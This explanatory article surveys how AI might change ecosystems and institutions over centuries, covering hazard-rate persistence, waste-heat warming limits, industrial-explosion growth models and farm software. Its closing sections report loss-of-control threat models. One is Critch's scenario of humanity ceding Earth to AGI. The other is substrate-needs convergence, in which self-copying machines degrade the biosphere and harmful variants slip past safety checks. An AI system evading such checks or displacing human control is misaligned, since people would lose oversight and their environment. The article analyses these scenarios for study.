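# The effects of AI systems on ecosystems and societies over centuries: pathways, evidence and methods of estimation

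## What studying AI's effects over centuries involves

Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) ask how its use could change ecosystems and human institutions over hundreds of years. AI here means software that does tasks which would otherwise take human thought, such as translating a letter or reading an X-ray. The work draws on ecology, economics, history and philosophy as much as on computer science. The main difficulty is that the technology is young and nobody can observe what it will have done by 2300. Analysts therefore have to reason from indirect evidence, and they need a few exact terms to do so.

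### The basic terms

A *deployed AI system* is an AI system in real use, rather than a research prototype, with whatever autonomy its operators give it. One example is a navigation app that picks drivers' routes. Such an app might start sending commuters down a lane beside a pond. The cars bring road salt and oil, rain washes both into the pond, and the frogs decline. An *impact pathway* is a chain of causes like this one, leading from the use of AI to a change in an ecosystem or a society.

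The pond loses *ecological integrity*, the capacity of an ecosystem to keep its characteristic species, structure and processes. A pond that still has its frogs, reeds and spring flooding has this integrity, while an ornamental pond with goldfish and a pump has very little, even if it looks healthier.

*Societal stability* is the capacity of a society's institutions to keep working and to recover from shocks. A town has it if the schools are open and the council is meeting again a month after a flood. A stable society can still be unjust. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) mentions Japan in the Tokugawa period, when the country largely gave up firearms and a samurai-dominated order lasted for more than 200 years. That society was very stable, but the peasants at the bottom had little reason to welcome its stability.

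The *counterfactual effect* of AI is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Some commuters would have found the lane by the pond anyway, so only the extra cars count. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of the light bulb. If Edison had not invented it, someone else probably would have soon afterwards, so he made it arrive sooner but may have changed nothing lasting. This comparison is hard to make over centuries because the analyst has to describe three hundred years of a world that lacks AI, or uses it differently, and no one can observe that world.

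### Where the field came from

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, proposed the subject as a field of study in its own right. Their complaint was that demographers, economists and others who study the human future mostly look a few decades ahead, often by extending existing trends. They defined a long-term trajectory as the path civilization takes over the whole period in which it could continue to exist, and sorted the possibilities into four classes:

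- status quo trajectories, in which civilization stays broadly as it is;
- catastrophe trajectories, in which one or more events do it significant harm;
- technological transformation trajectories, in which radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course;
- astronomical trajectories, in which it spreads beyond Earth.

AI appears mainly under technological transformation, though the classes overlap and a breakthrough could also lead to catastrophe or expansion into space. Baum and colleagues thought the status quo unlikely to last, partly because farming and industry have each overturned the existing order before and technology is now changing fast. They also argued that the Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, but this is irrelevant to the next 300 years.

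Clarke and Whittlestone focused on AI and counted an impact as long-term if later generations would still feel it. They took the far future to begin about 100 years after the decision to develop or deploy a system. They looked for ways AI could change the likelihood of a global catastrophe, premature human extinction, or lock-in, where some important feature of the world becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time. They also included any other lasting change in how good the world is, such as an end to all disease. The literature they reviewed fell into five areas: science, cooperation and conflict, power and inequality, epistemic processes (how a society produces and judges information), and the values that steer the future. They mapped the arguments but did not estimate how likely or how large any of the effects would be.

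Ecosystems hardly figure in either work. Clarke and Whittlestone mention climate change as a danger AI might help to reduce, enzymes that break down industrial waste, and a speculative scenario in which tiny self-replicating machines outcompete organic life. For Baum and colleagues, soil, phosphorus and climate matter mainly because the survivors of a catastrophe would need to farm. They even classify as status quo a future in which technical advances offset heavy environmental degradation and the human population holds steady, so a forest could disappear without changing the trajectory on their graph.

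Baum and colleagues also had mainly fast catastrophes in mind, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Sudden disasters can have effects that last for centuries. Industry arose only once, and survivors who lost it would have to rebuild it without the cheapest fossil fuels, which people have already burned. Slower processes such as warming or resource depletion give people more time to adapt, but the new conditions may last longer. These slower pathways are the main subject here.

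### How long an effect lasts

*Persistence* is how long an effect lasts after something has caused it. The usual way to handle it is through a *hazard rate*, the chance per year that an effect, institution or state of affairs comes to an end. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the chance that the effect is still there after *t* years is

S(t) = e^(−ht)

An effect's chance of survival falls exponentially over time because each year multiplies it by roughly 1 − *h*, where *h* is the annual hazard. At a hazard of 1%, about 37% of effects survive one century and about 5% survive three. At 0.1%, about 90% survive one century and about 74% survive three.

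A tenfold difference in the hazard rate separates an effect that has almost certainly gone by 2300 from one that is probably still there, and the two are hard to tell apart from a short record. If ten institutions were observed for twenty years, about two would be expected to end at the higher rate and most likely none at the lower. A single ending would not be very surprising at either rate.

The formula can also convert a probability into a rate. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity even odds of surviving the next century. Tarsney, in the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, converts this to a constant hazard of about 0.69% a year. At that rate, humanity would have a one-in-eight chance of surviving three centuries.

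For an action to make a lasting difference, the state it brings about must persist, and so must the state the world would otherwise have been in. Tarsney calls the second condition complement persistence in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, a paper on whether anyone can predictably influence the very distant future. The difference disappears if someone undoes it or if the same thing would have happened by then anyway. If both kinds of event arrive independently at constant rates, the total rate at which the difference disappears is the sum of the two.

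Suppose a firm drains a wetland to build a data centre. In this invented example, the chance that someone restores the wetland is 0.1% a year, and the chance that someone else would have drained it if the firm had not is 1% a year. After 300 years, there is a 74% chance that nobody has restored the wetland, but only about a 4% chance (e^(−3.3)) that the firm's decision still makes any difference. The first figure alone therefore doesn't show that the firm had a lasting effect.

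Tarsney acknowledges that a constant hazard rate is a simplification. Many people believe that the risk of catastrophe is unusually high now and will fall, but most of the risks that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago, so new ones may replace them. Tarsney's model begins a thousand years from now, when a constant rate is easier to defend than it is for the next three centuries. An analyst who expects the rate to change during those three centuries should add up the separate yearly hazards instead of using *ht*.

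If yearly decay rates of 1% and 0.1% seem equally likely, an effect's chance of lasting 300 years is the average of its chances under the two rates, or about 40%. Averaging the rates first gives 19%, which is too low. Over long periods, most of the chance of survival comes from the slower rate, so even a modest chance that an effect is very durable deserves attention.

### Calendar years and doublings of output

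Calendar years may be the wrong unit for studying AI's long-term effects if AI changes the pace of events. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technical progress in less than ten years. They reason that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times faster than the human total, so the combined effort rises sharply once AI's share rivals the human one.

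They illustrate the result by replaying the years after 1925 at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. They argue that this acceleration causes trouble because it is uneven. People do not think or learn any faster, and legislatures keep to their schedules, as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that superforecasters (people with strong track records in prediction) do not share many of these views.

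If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, some hazard rates would rise sharply. Suppose an institution has a 1% chance of ending in an ordinary year, and that the risk comes from technical and economic upheaval. Ten years at the faster pace would then be as dangerous as a century at the old one, and only 37% of such institutions would survive the decade.

One response is to measure time in doublings of economic output. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a model to estimates of world output over two million years and found three eras of growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 900 years among farmers. It has recently doubled in roughly 15 years in the industrial era, and the model implies a still shorter doubling time once the transition to industry is complete. But the eras span similar numbers of doublings, with about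 nine for hunting, between seven and eight for farming, and at least nine for industry. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, similarly notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while humanity's earliest doublings perhaps took millennia.

Measuring time in economic doublings also helps with forecasts. People who expect growth to speed up greatly, but don't know when, tend to date every later event to the start of the speed-up. Hanson (2020), in *Future Timeline, in Econ Growth Units*, therefore asked Twitter users how much the world economy would grow before various events, rather than in which year they would happen. At the recent pace, output grows a hundredfold in about 104 years, so 300 years would hold about 19 doublings. If output doubled every two years, those doublings would take less than 40 years. Hanson makes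 a similar calculation, with twenty doublings in forty years, in a passage quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

Answers to one poll question implied a 39% chance that the biosphere never falls below a tenth of its current level. A poll of several dozen Twitter users is poor evidence about this, and Hanson gives a good reason to doubt the figure, based on the survival formula. Each era can choose to reduce the biosphere that far, and a small chance of this in every period adds up to near certainty over enough periods, unless that chance shrinks fast enough.

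There are reasons not to rely too heavily on doublings. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence that productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) rises by steady increments rather than steady percentages. If so, each doubling takes longer than the last, and three centuries contain far fewer of them than steady percentage growth would produce. Models of accelerating growth have the opposite problem. In Roodman's best fit, output becomes infinite, with 2047 as the median date. Because infinite output is physically impossible, Roodman takes the result as a hint about direction, and as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could collapse as well as surge.

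Economic output may be a reasonable measure of time for studying the pressure that people put on ecosystems, but regrowth and soil formation should be measured in calendar years, because a growing economy does not make an oak mature or soil form any sooner. An estimate that covers both ecosystems and institutions needs both measures. A faster economy would also leave ecosystems less time to recover between disturbances.

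### What to count

An analyst has to decide what matters before measuring anything. Baum and colleagues note that ethical theories disagree about whether the natural environment has intrinsic value (value for its own sake) or only instrumental value (value for improving human civilization). Theories disagree in the same way about animal welfare. These views differ most in how they judge a future where people thrive while doing ever more harm to the rest of nature.

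If a company replaced an old forest with a well-run timber plantation, someone who values forests only for their use to people would track timber, clean water and flood protection, and might record no loss. Someone who cares about animals would track how many live there and how well they live, so they might score a forest full of starving deer badly. Someone who values the ecosystem itself would track its species, structure and processes, and would record a large loss on the day the forest was felled.

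The choice can even change whether the total is positive or negative. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and suggest that if animal welfare counts, the aggregate value of the present world may already be negative. Tarsney assumes, for simplicity, that animals on Earth fare about equally well overall whether or not an intelligent civilization exists here, so his model cannot account for harm to wildlife, however long the harm lasts. Ecological integrity and societal stability therefore need separate measures, and how to weigh one against the other is an ethical question that data cannot settle.

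Different kinds of evidence apply to different steps between the use of an AI system today and its effects on a wetland or a court system centuries later.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|
| Physical and economic calculation | How large could an effect become before it meets a limit? |
| Conceptual argument | By what steps could AI change an ecosystem or a society, and what must be true for each step to happen? |
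| Measurement | What do deployed AI systems use and do today? |
| Experiment and simulation | How do AI systems, and groups of them, behave under known conditions? |
| History | How long did comparable changes last, and what ended them? |
| Expert forecast | What do informed people expect, and how accurate have such forecasts been? |
| Long-range safety assessment | How have specialists justified claims about conditions centuries ahead? |

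## Calculations of energy use, waste heat and automated growth

A calculation can show how large an effect could become before it reaches a physical limit, regardless of what anyone intends. AI runs on electricity, and an economy automated by AI might use far more of it. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as *waste heat*, whatever its source, so ending carbon emissions would not end this heating. A data centre's electricity ends up warming air or water, and a lorry's energy ends up heating the road, the brakes and the surrounding air. In 1969 the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko pointed out that, at the growth rates of the time, heat from human energy use would be comparable to the energy arriving from the Sun in less than two hundred years.

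### The waste-heat limit

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) starts from an energy balance, in which Earth at a steady temperature must send out as much energy as it takes in.

Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at an intensity *S* of about 1,360 watts per square metre (W/m²). Earth catches it over a disc but spreads it over a sphere with four times the disc's area, so the average is *S*/4, or 340 W/m². The planet reflects a share *A* of about 0.3, its albedo, and absorbs the other 238 W/m². Technology adds a further *Q*. Meanwhile the surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature *T* (in kelvins), and the atmosphere lets part of that heat escape. Setting income equal to loss gives

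S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

where σ is a constant of physics and τ describes how easily heat gets out through the atmosphere. With no technology, *Q* is zero and the temperature is T₀, about 288 K (15 °C). Dividing the equation by its own *Q* = 0 version removes τ and σ:

(T/T₀)⁴ = 1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S)

Raising a temperature by 1% raises its fourth power by about 4%, so for small changes the fours cancel and the warming is roughly

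ΔT ≈ T₀ × Q / ((1 − A)S)

The world used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of primary energy in 2022. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 0.04 W/m², enough to warm the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 W/m², nearly seventy times as much. For waste heat to cause 1 K of warming, *Q* would have to reach about 3.3 W/m², or 83 times its 2022 level.

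How soon that happens depends on the growth rate. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reports that energy use grew by an average of 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024. The table uses the exact fourth-power equation and assumes that energy use grows at a steady rate from today's level and that none of the energy comes from sunlight.

| Warming | Energy use compared with today | Years at 2.14% growth | Years at 15% growth | Doublings |
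|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 83 times | 206 | 29 | 6.4 |
| 6 K | about 510 times | 291 | 42 | 9 |
| 42 K | about 4,300 times | 391 | 56 | 12 |
| 85 K (boiling) | about 10,800 times | 434 | 62 | 13.4 |

At one doubling a year, the last column also gives the time in years, so warming of 1 K would take between six and seven years. Balbi and Lingam chose the two middle thresholds, 6 K and 42 K. They took the first from ecological models by Strona and Bradshaw, in which rapid warming of about 6 K might be enough to collapse global biodiversity because species depend on one another. At 42 K above today's temperature, the planet could start losing its water.

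The dates are probably too late, because the formula holds the atmosphere and the albedo fixed. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Balbi and Lingam therefore treat their dates as upper bounds. Climate models of greenhouse warming imply roughly two and a half times as much warming per watt as this formula does. At that rate, warming of 1 K would require only 33 times today's energy use, and would arrive about 43 years sooner at 2.14% growth but only six at 15%. Because growth is exponential, even a large error in the physics moves the date by only a few doubling times.

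Solar power adds less heat because the sunlight was arriving anyway. A panel warms the planet only to the extent that it absorbs light that would otherwise have gone back to space. In Balbi and Lingam's model, panels with albedo *a* that supply power *P* add

Q = P × (A − a)/(1 − a)

A perfectly black panel (*a* = 0) adds 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it supplies, while fission, fusion and coal add about one watt. Switching to such panels would delay 1 K of warming by 56 years at 2.14% growth and by eight years at 15%.

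The figure of 0.3 is a lower bound because it applies to panels that turn all the light they absorb into electricity. A panel that turns a fifth of that light into electricity needs five times the area and adds about 1.5 watts of heat per watt of electricity. That is still less than the roughly three watts of heat that a nuclear reactor releases for each watt of electricity.

### Testing a date for boiling

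Nachtrieb and Smith applied this kind of physics to AI. They write the time to a limit as t = k/r, where *r* is the growth rate of energy demand. For a limit on yearly use, *k* is the natural logarithm of the factor by which demand must grow to reach it, so a limit ten times higher adds only 2.3 to *k*. They put *k* at about 10 for boiling, about 9 for matching the energy of all the sunlight that strikes Earth, and about 31 for matching the entire output of the Sun. Demand would reach the boiling limit in about 1,000 years if it grew by 1% a year, and in about 67 years if it grew by 15%.

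Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of 67 years until boiling is unsound as a forecast about AI because it applies the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, 15% a year, to the whole world's energy demand, 633 exajoules (EJ) a year. By their figures, AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, which is around 1.6 EJ, or 0.25% of world energy demand. (Their data appear to cover all data centres, so AI's share may be smaller.) AI's demand would have to grow about 400-fold to reach 633 EJ, which would take roughly 40 years at 15% a year. Boiling would then be about 107 years away.

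A smaller problem has the opposite effect. Their *k* of 10 implies a starting temperature near 255 K, the temperature Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from 288 K gives a *k* of 9.3, which corresponds to 62 years without the correction for AI's share.

Boiling is also too high a threshold for studying effects on ecosystems, since 6 K of warming takes about a twentieth of the heat. If AI's energy demand grew by 15% a year from its actual base, waste heat would cause 1 K of warming in about 70 years and 6 K in a little over 80. AI's energy use would have to multiply about 200,000 times to cause 6 K of warming, and the 15% growth rate comes from only five years of data. Nachtrieb and Smith list factors that could slow this growth, including electricity prices and more efficient hardware.

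### Where very fast growth could come from

World energy use could grow at 15% a year or more only if growth spread from data centres to mines, factories and power stations. An *industrial explosion* is very fast growth in physical production once machines can build and run more machines without human labour. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought labels a rough note, describes how one might unfold in three stages.

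In Forethought's scenario, automated growth begins with AI directing human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones while software advises them in real time, and AI would also reorganise whole firms. Forethought guesses that better workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and office staff moving into manual jobs would double it again, for about a tenfold increase in all. Robots then replace the manual workers and build more robots. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, but Forethought estimates that this would fall to about a year, partly because American manufacturing already produces about half the value of its own physical capital annually. In the final stage, very small machines copy themselves in days or weeks. The evidence for this stage comes from biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about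 six weeks. It shows that living things can multiply this fast, but not that anyone can engineer machines that do.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, examines the robot stage using much better data. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and that no other technology improves. The data are the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding an economy's fastest sustainable growth to these tables.

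An invented economy with two products shows how the method works. Each row gives what the economy must use up this year to have one unit next year.

| Product | Energy used | Machines used |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of energy | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One machine | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Suppose the economy has 200 units of energy and 100 machines. To have 400 units of energy and 200 machines next year, it needs 0.1 × 400 + 0.8 × 200 = 200 units of energy now, and 0.1 × 400 + 0.3 × 200 = 100 machines. It has exactly that, so everything doubles, and it can double again the year after. For any such table, the yearly growth factor is 1/λ, where λ is the larger solution of

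(λ − 0.1)(λ − 0.3) = 0.1 × 0.8

Here λ is 0.5 and output doubles each year. Real machines last longer than a year, and the full calculation allows for that.

If each new machine in the same economy also took one worker, and there were only 150 workers, the economy could never build more than 150 machines a year. This limit would no longer apply once machines could do the workers' jobs. The table also includes a case where a unit of energy takes 0.3 machines instead of 0.1, because solar farms need more equipment than gas wells. In that case, λ rises to 0.7 and doubling takes 1.9 years.

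Binder's results for the real tables are similar. A fully automated economy using American methods could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time is closer to two years than one. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive has little effect on the doubling time, since they are a small part of the total. If the economy reinvests half its output and consumes the rest, output doubles every 20 months.

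These rates apply to an economy already built for growth. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast, so Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

If energy use kept pace with output, it could grow 83-fold within about eleven years, even with this slower start. That scenario rests on demanding assumptions, including AGI, capable robots and people willing to keep reinvesting. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, judged that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

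### Objections and replies

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review nine arguments against explosive growth, which they define as world output in a year exceeding its previous peak by more than 30%. They give about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will occur before 2100.

In standard growth models, output pays for researchers, and their ideas raise output again. AI could remove the limit on the number of researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would then keep accelerating if the returns to ideas and the returns to everything else that investment can build add up to more than 1. They take 0.32 for ideas from existing estimates, so the rest need only exceed 0.68. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) objects to this calculation on the grounds that new ideas are getting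 harder to find. Research productivity in the United States halves about every 13 years, and the 0.32 could drift towards zero as ever more AI researchers work on the ideas that are left.

This is a good reason to doubt endless acceleration, but it doesn't affect Binder's calculation, which doesn't depend on research. Erdil and Besiroglu also present a simpler model without technical progress, in which growth reaches 30% if an AI worker costs about $15,000 and the economy saves a fifth of its output. They concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices if matching a human brain takes ten times as much computing.

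A more serious objection is that some tasks may resist automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks weak links, because cheap machines help less and less when every product still needs a slow human step. They base this view on the historical record. Markus' Academy's summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes about half of past growth to automation. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will not speed up until people have automated the vast majority of weak links.

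Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes the resulting forecasts that output will be about 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion may be detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the forecasters' fastest scenario, but expects at least 30%. If energy use grew at 13% a year, it would reach 83 times today's level in about 35 years.

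Binder replies that workers can move to the tasks that still need people. If one task in twenty still does, workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. Erdil and Besiroglu give a general formula in which the possible gain depends on the share of tasks left to people and on how easily other tasks can substitute for them. If people keep a tenth of tasks, the formula allows a 100-fold gain under moderate assumptions. If they keep a quarter, it allows only an eightfold gain under pessimistic ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by Davidson and colleagues in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

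For ecosystems, the size of the increase in output may matter more than its speed. If energy use rose in step with output, a 20-fold increase would cause only about 0.25 K of waste-heat warming, whether it took ten years or two hundred. A 100-fold increase would cause about 1.2 K. If weak links capped growth at 20-fold, they would largely avoid the waste-heat problem, but 20 times as many mines and factories would still place an enormous burden on land and water.

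Governments could also restrict automated growth. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that large data centres are easy to find and so easier to regulate. But they compare AI with nuclear weapons, where controls have been only partly effective, and with the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s England tried to keep its textile technology at home by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled both out anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up. Binder makes a similar argument that a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours, so at least one country would allow them. Neither argument shows that regulation would fail to slow growth, and a delay of a few decades would give ecosystems and institutions more time to adapt.

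The Foundation for American Innovation also doubts that anyone would buy so much. It argues that if owners spend all their income on more factories, production will exceed consumption, profits will collapse and the result will resemble China's ghost cities. Binder answers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that countries would keep investing to avoid falling behind their rivals.

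Ten times today's energy use would produce about 0.1 K of waste-heat warming. For warming to reach 1 K, production would have to grow far beyond what is needed for the standard of living associated with that tenfold increase, for example through an arms race or because machines kept building machines that no consumer wanted.

Industry could keep its waste heat off Earth by moving into space. Nachtrieb and Smith call collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step" if AI's demand keeps growing. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company, which is a possible conflict of interest but doesn't make the claim wrong. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, also favour moving data centres off Earth but point out that a vacuum is a good insulator, so orbiting machines can shed heat only by radiating it. At room temperature, a flat panel radiating from both sides loses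 about 900 W/m², so a one-gigawatt data centre needs roughly a square kilometre of radiator. Rocket launches also release heat on Earth. Beaming the power back to the ground would defeat the purpose, because it would end up as additional heat here. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, if energy use kept growing at 15% a year, it would take only another 133 years to rise from the level that would boil the Earth to the Sun's entire output.

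Erdil and Besiroglu don't dispute that resources must eventually stop growth, but they argue that the limits are too far off to prevent a burst of explosive growth. They estimate that energy use could rise about 1,000-fold before it matched the sunlight available. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could grow more than 60-fold. The argument about growth is persuasive, but its implications for ecosystems are alarming. A 1,000-fold rise in energy use from nuclear sources would warm the planet by about 11 K, almost twice the threshold for biodiversity collapse. The land that built-up areas could expand into includes nearly all the world's forests, farms and wetlands.

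### What the calculations leave out

With solar power, land runs short long before waste heat becomes serious. A panel in a sunny place might average 40 W/m² over day and night. Supplying ten times today's energy use would then take about 5 million square kilometres of panels, more than three times the area now built up. At 83 times today's use, the panels would cover over two-fifths of all habitable land. Electric motors and heat pumps waste less energy than engines and boilers, so these areas might be half as large, but that would leave room for only one more doubling of energy use.

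Area is a crude measure of harm. Solar panels in a desert and on a drained wetland count the same in an energy budget, though the wetland may have held hundreds of times as many breeding birds. A road or power line that takes up very little land can also cut a habitat in two.

Pollution is missing as well. Nachtrieb and Smith explicitly set aside farming, pollution, carbon emissions and climate change. Input-output tables record what industries buy from one another, so they include pollution only when someone pays to clean it up. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would hardly slow growth. For the same reason, scarcity would do little to discourage mining. Coal and gas could power an automated economy for longer than oil could. Binder expects climate damage to limit their use before supplies run out, but that depends on people deciding to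 leave them in the ground.

The calculations represent human choices only through the growth rate, which each one fixes in advance. Balbi and Lingam acknowledge that steady exponential growth may not last, and that a technological species might collapse, stop growing or expand into space. Energy use and output can also grow at different rates. Output has recently grown by about 3.7% a year, well above the long-run growth rate of energy use. If energy use grew at half its historical rate, waste heat would take more than 400 years to cause 1 K of warming, instead of 206. If energy use levelled off at ten times today's level, waste-heat warming would never reach 1 K.

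## Arguments about how AI could change ecosystems

Waste heat would threaten ecosystems only after an enormous rise in energy use. AI could change ecosystems much sooner by altering what people grow, mine, buy and protect. Most of the reasoning about these pathways is conceptual. Writers describe a chain of steps and argue that each would lead to the next. Because every step sounds likely, it is easy to overestimate the chance of the whole chain. If four steps each have a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all four occur is only 24%.

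### How farm software could reduce crop diversity

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) gives a framework for tracing environmental harm from AI's role in farming, industry and public life, rather than from its use of electricity and water. Farm-management software is an example of how the framework's three levels connect.

| Level | What it covers | Farm software |
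|---|---|---|
| Structural conditions | Concentrated power, weak regulation, pressure for profit, systems that outsiders cannot inspect | Developers train the software on data from large industrial farms, their most profitable customers |
| Amplifying mechanisms | Biased data, path dependence (earlier choices narrowing later ones), faith in technical fixes | The software gives poor advice about local crops, so small farmers switch to the ones it handles well |
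| Manifested impacts | Damage to land and wildlife, lost knowledge, weaker resilience | Fewer crops remain, and farmers forget how to grow the others |

The impacts can also reinforce their own causes. Farmers who have forgotten older methods depend more on the company that sells the software, which gives the company more say over what they grow. If they all grow the same crop, one pest or one piece of bad advice can hurt them all.

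Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, describes how drones that cut pesticide use can end up promoting monoculture (growing a single crop over a wide area), which is closely tied to heavy pesticide use. Few smallholders have access to the drones, so large farms increase their advantage and monoculture spreads.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that software leads to uniform crops. Software can tailor its advice to each field, and nothing about AI in general makes it favour wheat over millet. The bias comes from who pays for the software and whose data it uses, so a public collection of data on minor crops might remove much of it. Commercial pressure can also favour local models. A waste-sorting company told Schön and colleagues that it had given up on a universal model, partly because models trained at one site did not work well at others.

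AI's counterfactual effect on crop diversity may also be small. One of the experts interviewed thought this diversity had been declining for about two centuries, so only the additional loss would be attributable to AI. How long that loss lasts depends on what disappears. Farmers can switch crops from one year to the next, but they cannot replant a local variety once no seed remains.

Schön and colleagues based the framework on a literature review and six interviews, which they treat as illustrations, and they don't estimate the size of these effects. Because any level can affect any other, the framework can accommodate almost any harm and is hard to prove wrong, so it works better as a checklist than as a prediction.

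### Whether people protect only what they need

A more general worry is that AI could weaken people's reasons for looking after ecosystems at all. The argument from lost dependence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People protect ecosystems partly because they need food, clean water and breathable air.
2. An economy run by machines would need these things much less.
3. Protection weakens as the need for it falls.
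4. A machine-run economy would therefore protect ecosystems less.

Will Petillo's essay *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* considers whether AI with good goals would stay safe. He argues that humanity has some hope of not wrecking the natural world because people who damage their surroundings also harm themselves, as many have learned from local collapses. Machines may lack this reason for restraint, since they could poison a river and keep operating as before.

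People's dependence on nature has not protected it very well so far. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, which are estimated limits on how far people can safely disturb the Earth. Dependence also leads people to protect some parts of nature at the expense of others. People who depend on bread look after their wheat fields, and for centuries they have drained marshes to make more of them. Machines don't eat, so an economy that served only machines would lose one of the main reasons for clearing land, along with a reason to protect nature. But as long as people are around, their farms will be too, and the machines' mines and solar panels would take up more land.

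Some writers doubt that people protect nature mainly because they need it. Breakthrough Journal's *Protecting Nature Because We Want To, Not Because We Have To* presents conservation as a choice, which becomes easier when people grow more food on less land, use modern energy and live in denser cities. The economist Dean Baker compares conservation to repainting a house, which a family will put off if it is struggling to pay for food and heating. He calls the comparison "horribly oversimplistic", because lead in the air damages people's brains and wildfires have sharply raised Californian insurance costs. The comparison still suggests that a rich automated economy could protect more of nature than a poor one.

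That would only help if people still controlled the wealth. The owners of an automated economy would breathe the same air as everyone else, and some would love forests, but this would make no difference if nobody controlled the machines. The argument from lost dependence is therefore much stronger if people have already lost power.

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch personally estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out, probably by 2050, through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. This would happen after automated industries could sustain one another without people. Critch also estimates a separate 35% chance of extinction from an earlier loss of control. One reader replied that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction.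 This is a good objection to the early stages of the scenario but a weaker one to the later stages, when those people would have lost much of their power.

### Machines that reshape their surroundings

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the writer Remmelt Ellen go further and argue that even machines with good goals would eventually destroy life on Earth. They call this *substrate-needs convergence*, the substrate being the physical material that something is made of. Will Petillo (2024), in *Substrate Needs Convergence*, limits the theory to machine systems that are fully self-sufficient, so it does not apply to deployed AI systems, which depend on people for chips, power and repairs. Petillo's essay sets out the argument in nine steps, which reduce to these:

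1. No system can foresee or control all the effects of its actions, especially if it keeps repairing, changing and copying its own parts.
2. Some changed parts will happen to act in ways that help them last and multiply, and selection will make these more common.
3. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
4. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions, and machines have the competitive advantage.
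5. Self-sufficient machines will therefore eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever their original goals.

Suppose one design of factory leaks a chemical that kills the surrounding plants, and bare ground is easier to build on. Factories of that design will spread faster than cleaner ones, even if no machine wants more land or planned this outcome. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen compares the process to toxoplasma, a parasite that makes rats approach cats and then reproduces inside the cat. Ellen also argues that safety checks would make matters worse in one respect, because they remove the harmful variants they can detect and leave the ones they can't detect to spread.

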